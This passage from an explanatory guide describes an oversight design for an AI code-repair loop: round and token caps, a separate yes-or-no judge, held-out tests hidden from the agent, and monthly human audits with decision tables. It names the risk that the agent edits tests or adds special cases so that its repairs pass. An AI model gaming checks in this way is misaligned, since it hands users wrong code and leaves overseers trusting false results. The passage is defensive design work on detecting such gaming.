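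The formula assumes that the loop picks programs at random from those that passed, but real loops often favour the ones with the best scores. Still, it suggests auditing an output before it becomes an example, at least on hard tasks. When an audit finds a false accept, the company should delete it from the examples and review later outputs that used it.

### One loop from start to finish

Suppose the invoicing company allows up to 5% of repairs to be wrong, and its pilot found too few correct repairs after round six to justify a higher cap on rounds. The agent gets a readable copy of the visible tests, and the originals stay on another machine with the held-out tests. Its instructions forbid special cases and tell it how to report a faulty task. The judge, a separate call, sees the task and the code and answers yes-or-no questions drawn from the requirement.

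```
repeat up to 6 times, within 60 minutes and 2 million tokens:
    repair = generate(task, latest repair, latest feedback)
    if the agent reports a faulty task: hand over
    if the repair matches an earlier one:
        first time:   clear the history and start afresh
        second time:  hand over
    run the original tests
    if a test fails: feedback = the requirement it covers; next round
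    ask the judge
    if any answer is NO: feedback = the judge's counterexample; next round
    accept the repair and leave the loop
if no repair was accepted: hand over, "limit reached"
```

Ordinary code enforces all three limits, including during a round. Once an output is accepted, the program asks the agent for a final report, searches the log for edits to the tests, and runs the held-out tests.

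| Outcome | Action |
|---|---|
| Accepted in rounds 1 to 3, held-out tests pass, no warning sign | Deliver it. |
| Accepted in rounds 4 to 6 | A person reviews it before delivery. |
| A held-out test fails | A person takes over. The agent doesn't see the test. |
| The agent edited a test or added a special case | Withhold the repair and check whether the test is wrong. |
| The agent reports a faulty task | A person corrects the task and restarts the loop, or confirms that the task is sound. |
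| The run stalls or reaches a limit | A person gets the drafts and the reason. Nobody delivers the last draft as finished. |

Each month, people also review 60 random repairs from rounds one to three, whether or not the held-out tests passed. The number of wrong repairs determines what happens next:

| Wrong repairs in 60 | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the loop as it is. |
| 1 to 6 | Find the cause of each one and review another 60. Count both samples together. |
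| 7 or more | Stop automatic delivery until a changed loop has passed a new audit. |

If exactly 5% of early repairs were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain seven or more wrong ones only about 3% of the time. The company should separately count the wrong repairs that also passed the held-out tests, because those are the errors that reached users.

The right change to the loop depends on why the accepted outputs were wrong. Ordinary bugs call for more visible tests or a lower cap, special cases call for stricter instructions or fewer visible tests, and faults that the judge missed call for new questions or a new judge. After any change, the company measures the evaluator's errors again and replaces the held-out tests that guided the change.

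The 60 early reviews and 40 late ones take about 17 hours a month. A cap of three rounds would save nearly seven of those hours, but people would have to make the 30 correct late repairs themselves.
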